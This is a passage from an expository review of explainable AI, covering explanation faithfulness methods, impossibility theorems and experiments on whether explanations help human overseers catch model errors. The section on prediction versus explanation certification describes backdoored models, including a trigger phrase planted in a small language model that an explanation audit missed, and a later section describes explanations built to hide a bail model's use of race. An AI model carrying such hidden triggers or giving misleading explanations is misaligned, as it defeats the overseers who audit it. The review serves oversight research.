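Even if the officer knows both rates, she does not know whether the explanation on her screen is one of the 55 mistakes. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) developed versions of LIME and SHAP that give a range for every weight, because a different sample of altered copies would produce different weights. The new versions calculate these ranges with Bayesian statistics and estimate how many more copies the software must run to narrow a range to a chosen width. In the paper's tests, the ranges usually contained the weights calculated from a far larger sample.

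A weight can be misleading even when the range around it is narrow. In the credit model from the previous section, short history and high utilisation add 4 to the risk score only when they occur together. Suppose the software runs every combination of the applicant's four problems equally often. The best-fitting sum starts from −1 and gives each of these two problems a weight of 2, so it predicts a contribution of 3 instead of 4 for an applicant with both. As the number of copies grows, the range around each weight shrinks towards zero, but the shortfall of 1 remains because a sum of separate effects cannot express a joint effect. Slack and colleagues model this misfit separately from the uncertainty about the weights.

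Breeden (2025), in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, uses the misfit itself as the warning. His measure is the typical size of the gap between the model f and the local sum g on the altered copies z, with a greater weight w for copies closer to the original:

local error = √( Σ w (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ w )

In the credit example, the sum is off by 1 on every copy, so the local error is 1. Breeden advises lenders to calculate this error before looking at any explanation. If it is low, they can explain the forecast with the local sum. If it is high, they should discard both the forecast and the explanation and use a simpler model, such as a logistic regression, to make the decision. He argues that explanations become unstable where the forecast is unreliable, and that explaining such a forecast is therefore pointless.

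The local error is a sensible warning that the explanation may be inaccurate, but it is weak evidence about whether the forecast is right. A model that refuses everyone under 18 changes abruptly at the eighteenth birthday, so a smooth local sum fits badly there even though the refusal is certain. A model can also be smooth and wrong, for instance when it extends a trend to applicants unlike any in its training data. Breeden also tests the spread of the model's outputs over slightly altered copies of the application, but both measures describe the shape of the model, and neither compares its forecasts with what borrowers repaid.

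### Reasons proved to be sufficient

Logic offers a way to reach an error of zero, at least for one kind of claim. A set of factors S is a sufficient reason for an output if those factors guarantee it whatever the others are:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that has the same values as x on S

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find such sets with a solver, a program that searches exhaustively for a counterexample. The procedure starts with all the factors and removes them one at a time. After each removal, the solver looks for an application that has the remaining factors but gets a different decision. If the solver finds one, the procedure restores the removed factor; otherwise, it leaves the factor out. The factors left at the end provably guarantee the decision, and removing any of them would break that guarantee.

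Suppose the credit applicant's lender refuses any score above 3. Delinquency and inquiries add up to 5.5, and short history and high utilisation add up to 4, so either pair is a sufficient reason for refusal whatever the rest of her file contains. A notice that gave either pair would have no error as a statement of what was enough to refuse her. But if she corrected both delinquency and inquiries, she would still score 4 and be refused. To get the loan, she has to correct at least one problem from each pair. A proof therefore covers only the claim it is about, and an applicant who reads "sufficient" as "these are the things to fix" will be misled even if the notice is accurate.

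The words "whatever the others are" also include combinations that never occur, such as a teenager with a twenty-year credit history, and one such counterexample can force an extra factor into the explanation. Probabilistic versions avoid this by requiring the output to stay the same only in most cases. In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro and colleagues look for a short rule and sample cases that satisfy it until they are confident that, for example, 95 per cent get the same output. The result then depends on how the software draws its samples.

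Computing these reasons is slow. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) proves that finding the smallest set of factors that fixes the output with a given probability is infeasible in general. No fast algorithm can even find a reasonable approximation to that set unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. These are worst-case results, but solvers can handle decision trees and small networks.

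*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to decide from a short list of reasons in the first place. A first network turns a picture into a list of concepts. A second, called Merlin, selects a few of them, and a third, called Arthur, classifies the picture from that selection alone. The selected concepts could become a code between Merlin and Arthur. If Merlin always selected "grass" for pictures of cats, Arthur would learn to answer "cat", and the explanation would cite grass. A fourth network, Morgana, therefore selects concepts meant to make Arthur misclassify the picture. If Morgana selected "grass" for a picture of a horse, Arthur would learn not to rely on the code. Arthur may also decline to answer.

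The evaluator can measure how often Arthur fails with Merlin's selection and how often Morgana leads him to a wrong class. If both rates are low and some further conditions hold, a theorem guarantees that pictures sharing the selected concepts nearly always belong to the same class. Two of these conditions limit how strongly features correlate and how much weaker Morgana can be than Merlin. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can in general estimate either quantity from data. They treat the theorem as motivation and do not measure the bound in their experiments. An overseer would therefore get two useful error rates but no numerical guarantee, and the rates look better than they should if Morgana is a poor adversary. The theorem also takes the list of concepts as given, so it does not cover errors by the first network, such as detecting whiskers where there are none.

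### Certificates for planners

Guarantees are much easier to get when the system consists of written rules. Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, explains the decisions of a program that schedules photographs by Earth observation satellites. The program chooses the most valuable schedule of customer orders that satisfies constraints on storage, cloud cover, ground-station contacts and the time a satellite needs to turn. Khan, who works at Serana AI, wants every explanation to be a certificate that someone can check against those constraints.

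When an operator asks why the program rejected an order, the software forces the order into the schedule and runs the solver again. If no schedule is possible, it removes constraints one by one, restoring any whose removal makes a schedule possible. The remaining constraints together block the order, and each is necessary to that conflict. For example, the operator might read that the order needs a particular pass over the target, that this pass clashes with one serving another customer, and that no other pass leaves time to send the data down. If a schedule with the order exists, the explanation lists the orders the new schedule would displace and the value it would lose. For a what-if question, the software searches for the least disruptive change that would make room for the order, then solves the whole problem again to confirm that it works.

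On a test schedule, all 15 constraints that the certificates cited passed the check, and so did all 7 proposed changes. The explanations stayed the same when Khan restarted the solver with different random seeds. A post-hoc method that inferred the causes from outside gave a wrong cause in 29 per cent of cases and missed part of the explanation whenever a rejection had several joint causes.

The perfect score mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since the procedure tests each constraint before citing it. The score also covers only the solver's constraints, not the weather, so a certificate that cites cloud is sound even if the forecast was wrong. This part of the method does not transfer to a neural network, which has no list of constraints to cite. The last step does transfer, because anyone who can run a lender's model can check a proposed change before telling the applicant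 about it.

### Guarantees about parts of a network

Researchers often label a neuron, a small computing unit in a neural network, with the concept that seems to activate it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a pneumonia detector with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but responds to the markings of a particular hospital. To choose a label, researchers usually run the network on a set of test images and pick, from a list of candidate concepts, the one whose presence best matches the neuron's activity. If the list is long, a concept may match by chance.

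Yan and colleagues limit how much luck can contribute. If C is the number of concepts on the list, then with probability 1 − δ the measured agreement is close to the true agreement for every concept at once, and the gap is at most

√( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95 per cent confidence, the error bound is 2.3 percentage points. The proof assumes a finite list of concepts and test images drawn independently from the population to which the label will apply, so it does not cover a new hospital with different scanners. The paper also describes how to resample the test images to produce a set of concepts that has a stated probability of including the right one.

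A tight bound on the wrong quantity does not help much. In one of the paper's simulations, the neuron is active in 5 per cent of images and the concept is present in 0.1 per cent. They agree in 95 per cent of images, mainly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept usually absent, yet the concept appears in fewer than 2 per cent of the images that activate the neuron. An evaluator can measure this last share, called precision, instead of agreement, but then only the 500 or so images that activate the neuron count towards the sample, and the margin of error rises from 2.3 points to about 10. Even a correct label does not show whether a given diagnosis depended on that neuron.

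In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny language-model-style networks to output the largest of a few numbers, worked out how the networks did it, and used that understanding to prove a minimum accuracy. Running every possible input would prove the accuracy without any understanding, but four numbers between 0 and 63 already give about 16.8 million inputs. An explanation shortens the proof by showing which parts of the calculation matter. For the parts it leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst case. A more faithful explanation leaves less to assume, so the proof can guarantee a higher accuracy. The gap between the proved and the actual accuracy therefore indicates how much the explanation has missed.

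Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. They also found that the parts of a model left unexplained are the obstacle to doing the same for large models. These parts look like noise, and their effects largely cancel in practice, but a proof with no information about them must add up their worst cases at every step. Tools that trace circuits in large language models also record unexplained parts, as error terms, but don't prove how much they matter.

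### What simplicity rules out

Some of these proofs may be impossible. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it, and proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation gave the same output on every input, its program would also reproduce the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

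This turns Rudin's remark that explanations must be wrong into a theorem, but the theorem still allows an explanation to be very good. A surrogate could match the lender's model on every application it will ever receive and differ only for an applicant aged 300. Rao tries to show that the error must often be large. He starts with a model that is a table of random yes-or-no answers, one for each possible input, and claims, incorrectly, that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. An explanation that stores 60 per cent of the answers and gives "no" for the rest is well short of the full table, but it is wrong on only about half of the remaining 40 per cent, or 20 per cent of the inputs. His reasoning does hold for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length. However, trained models are not random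 tables, because they work by picking up regularities.

The same weakness affects Rao's result that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. He argues that the error stops being negligible as the model becomes more complex than a person can grasp. But the bound used in his proof is only the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a risk score in whole percentage points, the bound is one point on one input, however complex the model is. The result still implies that a regulator cannot demand explanations that are both simple and right about every conceivable case, but it doesn't rule out demanding a low error on the cases that occur. Someone has to measure whether a given method achieves that.

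*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) contains a more damaging result about SHAP and similar methods. The result covers every method whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and whose attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. For reasonably flexible kinds of model, someone who sees only these attributions may do no better than chance at predicting how a small change in a factor would affect the output.

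An exact attribution may not tell an applicant whether earning slightly more would lower her risk, which she is likely to ask. Suppose the lender's model uses only income and puts her risk 20 points above the average. SHAP attributes all 20 points to income. It would do so whether a small rise in income would lower her risk or raise it, because it compares her with the average applicant, not with someone who earns slightly more.

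The theorem describes what can happen across a class of models, and SHAP may do better on the ones lenders use. Checking whether it does requires changing the factor and running the model again, which already answers the applicant's question. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that repeated runs of the model can answer a precisely defined question better than many attribution methods.

### Same test results, different reasons

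*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that two models can have identical results on every test of their decisions and still work differently, so a lender cannot skip checking explanations by testing decisions very thoroughly. The proof takes a sound model and adds one input that is zero in all the test data. The sound model ignores this input, but a compromised copy gives it a large weight. While the input is zero, the weight has no effect, so the two models give identical outputs and score the same on any measure of accuracy or confidence that depends on those outputs. Once the input becomes nonzero in use, the compromised model starts to make different decisions. In a simulation with 12 inputs, its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41.

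The paper calls this a separation between predictions and "explanation fidelity", and reports that fidelity fell from 1 to below 0.19. But it defines fidelity as one minus the distance between the model's current sensitivities to its inputs and a reference profile recorded earlier. This measures how much the model has changed, not how accurately an explanation describes it. The compromised model would still score below 0.19 if an explanation correctly reported the large weight on the hidden input. A model that had discriminated by postcode from the start would score 1 as long as it kept doing so.

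The theorem is still useful to an overseer because it shows that good decisions on test data cannot replace a measurement of explanation error. The drift measure is also useful because it can indicate that an old measurement may be out of date. When Shakhovska and colleagues deleted 70 per cent of a text classifier's weights, the profile moved by 0.26, past their limit of 0.20, but the predictions still passed their check. An error rate measured before the deletion might no longer have applied.

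They conclude that detecting such a compromise before deployment requires access to the inside of the model, and that a system available only through a vendor's interface therefore cannot be certified against it. This is stronger than what they prove, because the theorem covers an evaluator who only watches the model's outputs on a fixed set of test data. An evaluator who can choose the inputs can switch on the hidden input and see the output change, which takes a few runs for a model with 12 inputs. If the hidden input is a secret phrase in a language model, the evaluator would have to guess the phrase, and outside testing may well fail.

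Looking inside a model does not always succeed either. In one experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in the training messages of a simple classifier, which learned to treat any message containing it as popular. At the strongest setting, the cue worked on 88 per cent of messages, while accuracy on similarly doctored test data rose from 0.73 to 0.89. As the classifier came to rely on the cue, its sensitivity profile rose from 0.10 to 0.18. That was still below the paper's limit of 0.20, so a lender applying the limit would have passed the classifier. They then planted a trigger phrase in a small language model. The phrase worked nearly every time, but an audit of the model's explanations on ordinary messages found nothing, because none of those messages contained it.

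### Can anyone know the error?

All these methods assume that people can find out how wrong an explanation is. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, denies this. He argues that engineers use machine learning to find patterns that people cannot put into words, such as what all handwritten sevens have in common. An explanation in human terms is therefore a translation of those patterns. Nobody knows the model's language, so nobody can judge the translation, just as someone who knows no German cannot judge a translation from German. "For all we know", he writes, the translations are extremely poor.

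The objection matters most for what Robbins calls non-verifiable outputs. Some outputs are verifiable because a third party can check them, as when a biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous. Others are verifiable by their results in a game with clear rules, as when a strange move by the Go program AlphaGo turned out to help win the match. Robbins sees no ethical need to explain verifiable outputs, though he accepts that an explanation might give researchers an idea to test. But nobody can check whether a hiring program picked the best candidate, since even a successful employee may have been worse than a rejected one. He puts loan refusals in the same group. In these cases the overseer has to judge the reasons themselves, which a post-hoc explanation may mistranslate. Robbins compares relying on such an explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone,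 without speaking to its members.

The line between the two groups is less clear than he suggests, because checking takes money and time. A doctor will biopsy a mole that the program classifies as cancerous but may not biopsy one it classifies as harmless, even though missing a cancer is the worse mistake. A lender can see whether the people it accepted repaid, but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

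The translation argument fails for any explanation that makes a testable prediction. Someone who knows no German can test the claim that a sentence means "please close the door" by saying it to several Germans and seeing whether they close the door. Similarly, Robbins's outside committee could send the hiring committee pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's sex and count how often the decision changes, which is how researchers test human employers for discrimination. The test is easier with a model, which can answer thousands of altered applications without the earlier ones affecting its later answers. It shows whether "sex made no difference" is true for those applications and how often an explanation method gets this wrong, but not how the model represents sex internally.

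A second way to measure an explanation's error is to plant a mechanism in the model, so that researchers know what the explanation should show. Yona and Greenfeld did this with images in which only one object determined the label. In the experiment with the planted cue, half of the twenty largest increases in attribution belonged to the cue, so the method found it, whereas the audit of the language model missed the trigger phrase. Results like these measure the kind of error that Robbins thinks nobody can measure. It is less certain that they apply to patterns a model has learned for itself. A planted cue is usually simple and easy to name, and a method that finds it may still miss a diffuse learned pattern.

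Robbins's argument is stronger for patterns of that kind. A model with no access to race can reconstruct it from a combination of address, name and other details that no one has thought to list, and an evaluator cannot switch off a factor that nobody can describe. Even then, an evaluator can sometimes measure the size of the gap in an explanation without knowing what is missing, as with the 4 points that the credit applicant's notice left unexplained. A loan officer who knows of such a gap has reason to look further before she signs the refusal, even if nobody can yet tell her what accounts for it.

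## Do imperfect explanations help people catch AI mistakes?

How often explanations are wrong matters to an overseer only if explanations change what she does. Researchers test whether they do by giving people an AI's outputs, some of them wrong, and recording which ones people follow. Most of these experiments compare giving an explanation with giving none, so they cannot show how accurate an explanation has to be. Only a few vary how faithful the explanation is.

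### Experiments that vary faithfulness

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations at four exact levels of faithfulness. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained either an added peak (class A) or an added valley (class B), hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map was meant to mark the stretch that had decided the class. For one group, the map covered the right stretch. For the other three, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without feedback.

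People with correctly placed maps (100 per cent overlap) predicted 69.0 per cent of the decisions, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They predicted 62.5 per cent at 85 per cent overlap, 54.4 per cent at 70 and 52.5 per cent at 55. So a map with 70 per cent overlap was almost useless, and reducing the overlap further did little more harm. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive, as the true effect of that reduction could be anything from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 2.

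The averages don't show that, even with correctly placed maps, some participants scored highly while others did little better than chance. With less faithful maps, nobody scored highly, and at 70 and 55 per cent nobody got more than 15 of the 20 right. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their scores only when the maps were fully correct, so an overseer's feeling that she understands a system is poor evidence that its explanations are faithful.

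The experiment tested whether people could learn how a model decides. It did not test whether they could catch mistakes, because the imaginary model never misclassified a line.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an experiment in which the AI made mistakes. Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again while seeing a classifier's labels. The classifier was right 97, 76 or 3 per cent of the time. In each tweet, some participants saw highlights on four words that had driven the classifier's label, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights. When the researchers ran the classifier on the highlighted words alone, it gave its original label at least 97 per cent of the time for the words that had driven the label, and 72 to 77 per cent of the time for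 the random words.

Participants trusted the 76 per cent classifier slightly less with random highlights, giving it an average trust score of 2.2, against 2.6 with faithful highlights or none. With the 97 per cent classifier, however, faithful highlights made mistakes more persuasive. Participants who could switch from a right label to the classifier's wrong one did so at a rate of 0.36 with faithful highlights, 0.17 with random ones and 0.06 with none. These rates rest on a handful of people, because each group had about 30 members and each member had only one chance to make that switch with this classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous, and the three rates were nearly equal with the 76 per cent classifier. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more faithful explanation makes errors easier to see, since the words that misled the classifier may well mislead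 the reader too.

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison et al., 2024) asked people to identify birds with the help of an AI whose explanations were sometimes deliberately wrong. Baer and colleagues report that the wrong explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. They describe similar results from Spitzer and colleagues, who used architectural styles, and from Cabitza and colleagues, who used logic puzzles. In Spitzer's experiment, people who had worked with wrong explanations also did worse when they later worked alone.

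These three experiments show that a clearly wrong explanation can do harm, but they provide less evidence about faithfulness than they seem to. The wrong explanations contradicted the picture or puzzle participants saw, but an explanation can do that and still be faithful to the model. For example, if a model mistakes a shadow for a black wing and identifies the bird on that basis, "black wing" is a faithful explanation of its decision even though the bird has no black wing.

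Other researchers have compared existing explanation methods to see whether those with better faithfulness scores help people more. Baer and colleagues describe two such studies with images. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the scores and how well people and AI performed together. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the scores and how well people predicted the model's behavior, and on some datasets people made worse predictions with the more faithful explanations. The methods also differed in how detailed and complex their maps looked, so neither study isolates the effect of faithfulness.

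For someone deciding whether to approve a model, the danger is an explanation that leaves out factors the model relies on. In *How Do I Fool You?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a bail model that relied on race and gender and explained it to people with legal training. Some of the explanations matched the model's outputs closely but cited acceptable factors in place of race and gender. People who saw these were much more willing to trust the model than people whose explanations revealed its use of race and gender. The study measured trust in the model as a whole, not whether people could find errors in single decisions.

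### Explanations of a biased model

AI mistakes are harder for doctors to catch, because a model can be biased without appearing biased in any single case. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On their own, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. An ordinary model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with heat maps raised it by 4.4.

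The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the disease. A clinician who read them correctly had grounds to reject the prediction, but the explanations did not prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

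This study varied whether clinicians saw an explanation, not how faithful the explanation was. It also reports accuracy, which can change for different reasons. For example, if clinicians had become suspicious of every prediction, they would have rejected more of the biased ones without being any better at recognising them.

### Better detection or more overriding

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two possibilities. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output and the response is an override. Let H be the share of wrong outputs she overrides and F the share of right outputs she overrides. Then:

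sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 20 per cent becomes −0.84 and 60 per cent becomes 0.25. Sensitivity measures how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones, and it is zero if she overrides both equally often. Bias measures how reluctant she is to override anything, and it is negative if she overrides readily.

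Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 decisions, of which 20 are wrong, and an override always reverses the decision. The table compares her results without explanations and with each of two explainers.

| | Wrong decisions overridden (of 20) | Right decisions overridden (of 80) | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c | Right after review (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 10 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 74 |
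| Explainer that makes her more suspicious | 14 | 30 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 64 |
| Explainer that makes her more discerning | 12 | 11 | 1.34 | 0.42 | 81 |

The explainer that makes her suspicious does not change her sensitivity. With it, she catches four more mistakes than she did without explanations but also reverses 14 more sound decisions, which is worthwhile only if a missed mistake does more than three and a half times the harm of a needless reversal. She could have had the same result by deciding to override the model more often. She catches the most mistakes with this explainer, so a study that counted only caught mistakes would rank it best. Only the last explainer makes her better at the task, and she makes more right decisions than the model's 80 only when she uses it.

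Explanations can also bias people the other way, making them more willing to accept whatever the AI recommends. If the AI is usually right, people's decisions then become more accurate even though they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

### Experiments that add an explanation

Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) ran an experiment with real datasets in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. Seeing the AI's prediction tended to make people more accurate, but they found no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved accuracy further. People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, and explanations did not significantly change how well they did so.

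Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with an AI's verdict on each, and 75 per cent of the verdicts were right. Half the participants also read a short explanation written by a language model. Explanations made people more likely to follow right verdicts (74.6 per cent, against 69.9 per cent without explanations) but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong ones (37.7 per cent, against 40.0 per cent without explanations).

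The final decisions were somewhat more accurate with explanations, because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. By the formulas above, sensitivity was 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them. Both values are low, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI depended on whether it was right. Explanations could still have modestly raised or lowered the share of errors people caught. If people caught 40 per cent of errors without explanations, the confidence interval for the share caught with them runs from roughly 32 to 44 per cent. Even the group with the most information made the right decision in only 66.9 per cent of trials, fewer than if it had accepted every AI verdict.

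The same experiment also produced an almost pure case of bias towards following the AI. Some participants also saw the separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs and from the technical details. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not these two verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but people treated it as confirmation. When they could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed 80.0 per cent of right verdicts, up from 70.8, and overrode 25.0 per cent of wrong ones, down from 37.5. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed made no difference. An overseer could easily make the same mistake when several explanations of one output agree because they share a source.

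More persuasive writing did not help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw the prediction of GPT-4o, a language model that was right about 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but the extremely persuasive version seems to have put some readers off.

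If people had simply followed more of the AI's predictions, right and wrong alike, their accuracy should have risen slightly. Marusich and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more, which suggests that explanations made people less discerning. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the result on overall reliance. They gave participants feedback after every decision, which should have helped them learn when the AI was unreliable.

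Explanations can make people more confident in their answers without making those answers more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map. They could change their answer both times. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and stayed level, at 48.8 per cent, after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

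A second study compared forms of AI help on the same kind of puzzle, with 20 people in each group. People who saw only the AI's answer did about as well as people who also saw a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each option. People with written explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, while people with probabilities corrected 37.5 per cent. With groups this small, the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance.

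None of these studies measured whether the explanations were faithful, so they can't show whether more faithful ones would have worked better. They show what happened when people received explanations of unknown quality, as people usually do outside the laboratory. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites two earlier studies in which models that are readable by design gave people no significant advantage over post-hoc explanations. If that holds generally, Rudin's readable models would remove the error from the explanation without making overseers better at judging single decisions.

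### When people can check the answer

To account for the disappointing results, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. A list of influential factors describes how the model reached its answer, but a loan officer who learns that debt counted heavily still cannot tell whether the applicant will repay.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Someone must decide whether there is a way through, and the AI answers yes. Without an explanation, the person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI also draws a path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The check can confirm the AI's answer but cannot refute it, because a path that crosses a wall does not prove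 that the maze has no way through.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested explanations on mazes of this kind. People accepted fewer wrong answers when a highlighted path made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. The researchers simulated both the AI and its explanations, so the path did not describe how any model had solved the maze. It helped people by giving them a possible solution to check. The result is therefore evidence for making answers easy to check, but it doesn't show whether more faithful explanations would help.

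Fok and Weld similarly conclude that for these decisions "explanation faithfulness is largely irrelevant". They limit the claim to people judging one recommendation at a time, so it does not cover engineers looking for faults or auditors looking for discrimination. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model used race needs to know how the model made its decisions, and checking whether applicants repaid would not tell her that.

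To support their thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results and note whether, in each, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the other 24, they found no clear benefit from the explanation. The pair did better in three of those, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking, presumably with the outcomes already known. The test is also demanding, since an explanation can help a person a great deal and still fail if the AI alone does better than the pair.

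In one study, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people multiple-choice logic questions from the US law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right on six out of ten. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5 per cent right. Those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5 per cent right, which was better than the AI alone.

The share of the AI's right answers that people accepted rose from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, and the share of its wrong answers that they corrected rose from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. A change in people's willingness to agree with the AI could not alone produce both increases. Each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

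Checking may well explain the improvement, because a reader can compare each step of a logical argument with the question. But Fok and Weld had classed written explanations for an earlier logical reasoning task as not checkable. Cohen and colleagues reused expert-written explanations from the research group behind that earlier study, and people who read them got only 55.5 per cent right. So on the same kind of question, one set of explanations produced a much larger gain than another. Whether an answer is checkable seems to depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task. The thesis is hard to test unless someone can judge checkability before seeing the results.

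People can also check an AI's verdict if they are given the evidence behind it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people consider eight claims that an AI had judged true or false. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict with one click, then either use the verdict or ask for more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict, one read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and one saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

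The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts. They used a wrong verdict 39.5 per cent of the time with the first kind of explanation, 32.1 per cent with the second and 35.5 per cent with neither. The formulas also apply to these rates if asking for more research counts as rejecting the verdict. The table shows these results alongside those for used cars.

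| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars, no explanation | 40.0% | 30.1% | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Used cars, explanation | 37.7% | 25.4% | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Claims, no explanation | 64.5% | 27.2% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Claims, explanation of the verdict | 60.5% | 23.9% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Claims, explanation of the uncertainty | 67.9% | 28.6% | 1.03 | 0.05 |

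These sensitivities are approximate because they come from group averages. Within each experiment, explanations hardly changed them. Sensitivity was about three times as high for the claims as for the cars, probably partly because people could settle many of the claims by reading two documents, whereas a car listing doesn't settle what the car is worth. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and the claims experiment had no group without access to the documents, which would be needed to measure how much they helped.

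Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people followed links to outside sources. Explanations partly replaced this checking. In the group without them, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had them. Skipping the documents saves time when the explanation summarises them fairly, but an overseer who relies on an unfaithful summary instead of reading them loses her best chance of noticing the problem.

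In many of the decisions that most need oversight, people have nothing like a maze path or a short document to check the AI's answer against. A loan officer can compare the income on the form with the payslip and rerun the model with a different income, but she cannot check whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The experiments give little reason to expect that an explanation, faithful or not, will help her catch the model's mistakes about who would repay.

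### Does any result support a numerical threshold?

No experiment here shows how faithful an explanation must be before it helps people catch mistakes. Baer and colleagues come closest, with results that suggest a threshold somewhere above 70 per cent overlap for learning how a model works. They tested only four levels of overlap, so they could not locate the threshold more precisely. Their comparison between 85 and 100 per cent, the range where a regulator would most want an answer, was inconclusive.

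Even a precise figure from that experiment would not justify a rule that explanations must be right 70 or 85 per cent of the time. Every map in the 70 per cent group was off by the same amount, so each missed part of the right stretch and marked some of the wrong one. A different method might place 70 per cent of its maps perfectly and the rest uselessly, with about the same average overlap. If people scored 69 per cent with the perfect maps and 50 per cent with the useless ones, they would average 63 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for Baer's participants, assuming the useless maps did not stop them from learning from the others. The effect on people depends on how errors are spread across cases, which is another reason not to rely on average accuracy alone.

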